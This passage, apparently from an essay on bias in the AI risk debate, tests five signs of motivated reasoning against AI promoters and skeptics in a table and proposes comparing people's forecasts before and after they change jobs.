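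Skeptics also have interests. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told Fridman that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Academics who have spent years calling AI hype would be embarrassed to be wrong. Group loyalty may affect everyone, and Field notes that the online debate has become tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". Nobody has measured whether these labels bias people as party loyalty did in Thaler's experiments.

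### The five signs applied to both sides

| Sign | Promoters | Critics and skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven scrutiny | Andreessen demands a test of the danger but not of the promise | Evidence missing |
| Conclusions that go beyond the results | Amodei's video left out conditions that his 2024 essay had included | Karanam's title claims more than the survey question can show |
| Views that change with the job | Industry guests are less pessimistic, but before-and-after evidence is missing | Safety researchers are far more worried, but before-and-after evidence is missing |
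| Risk and benefit estimates that move together | Field's respondents who want AGI soon tend to trust the off switch | Those who never want it tend not to; either belief may have come first |
| Quicker reactions to welcome news | Kurzweil postponed a date but kept his confidence; wider evidence is missing | Litt conceded his bet early, which counts against bias; wider evidence is missing |

The table's examples come from a few well-known people and two small surveys or texts, so they can't show which side is more biased. The most useful missing evidence would come from people who change jobs. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. Someone could do the same with podcast guests who have appeared more than once, and with people who leave a developer for a safety group.

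If engineers became more optimistic only after joining a company, a selection effect could not explain the change. They might have learned something reassuring at work, but then their dated forecasts should also have become more accurate. If their forecasts became more optimistic but not more accurate, motivated reasoning would be the likelier explanation.
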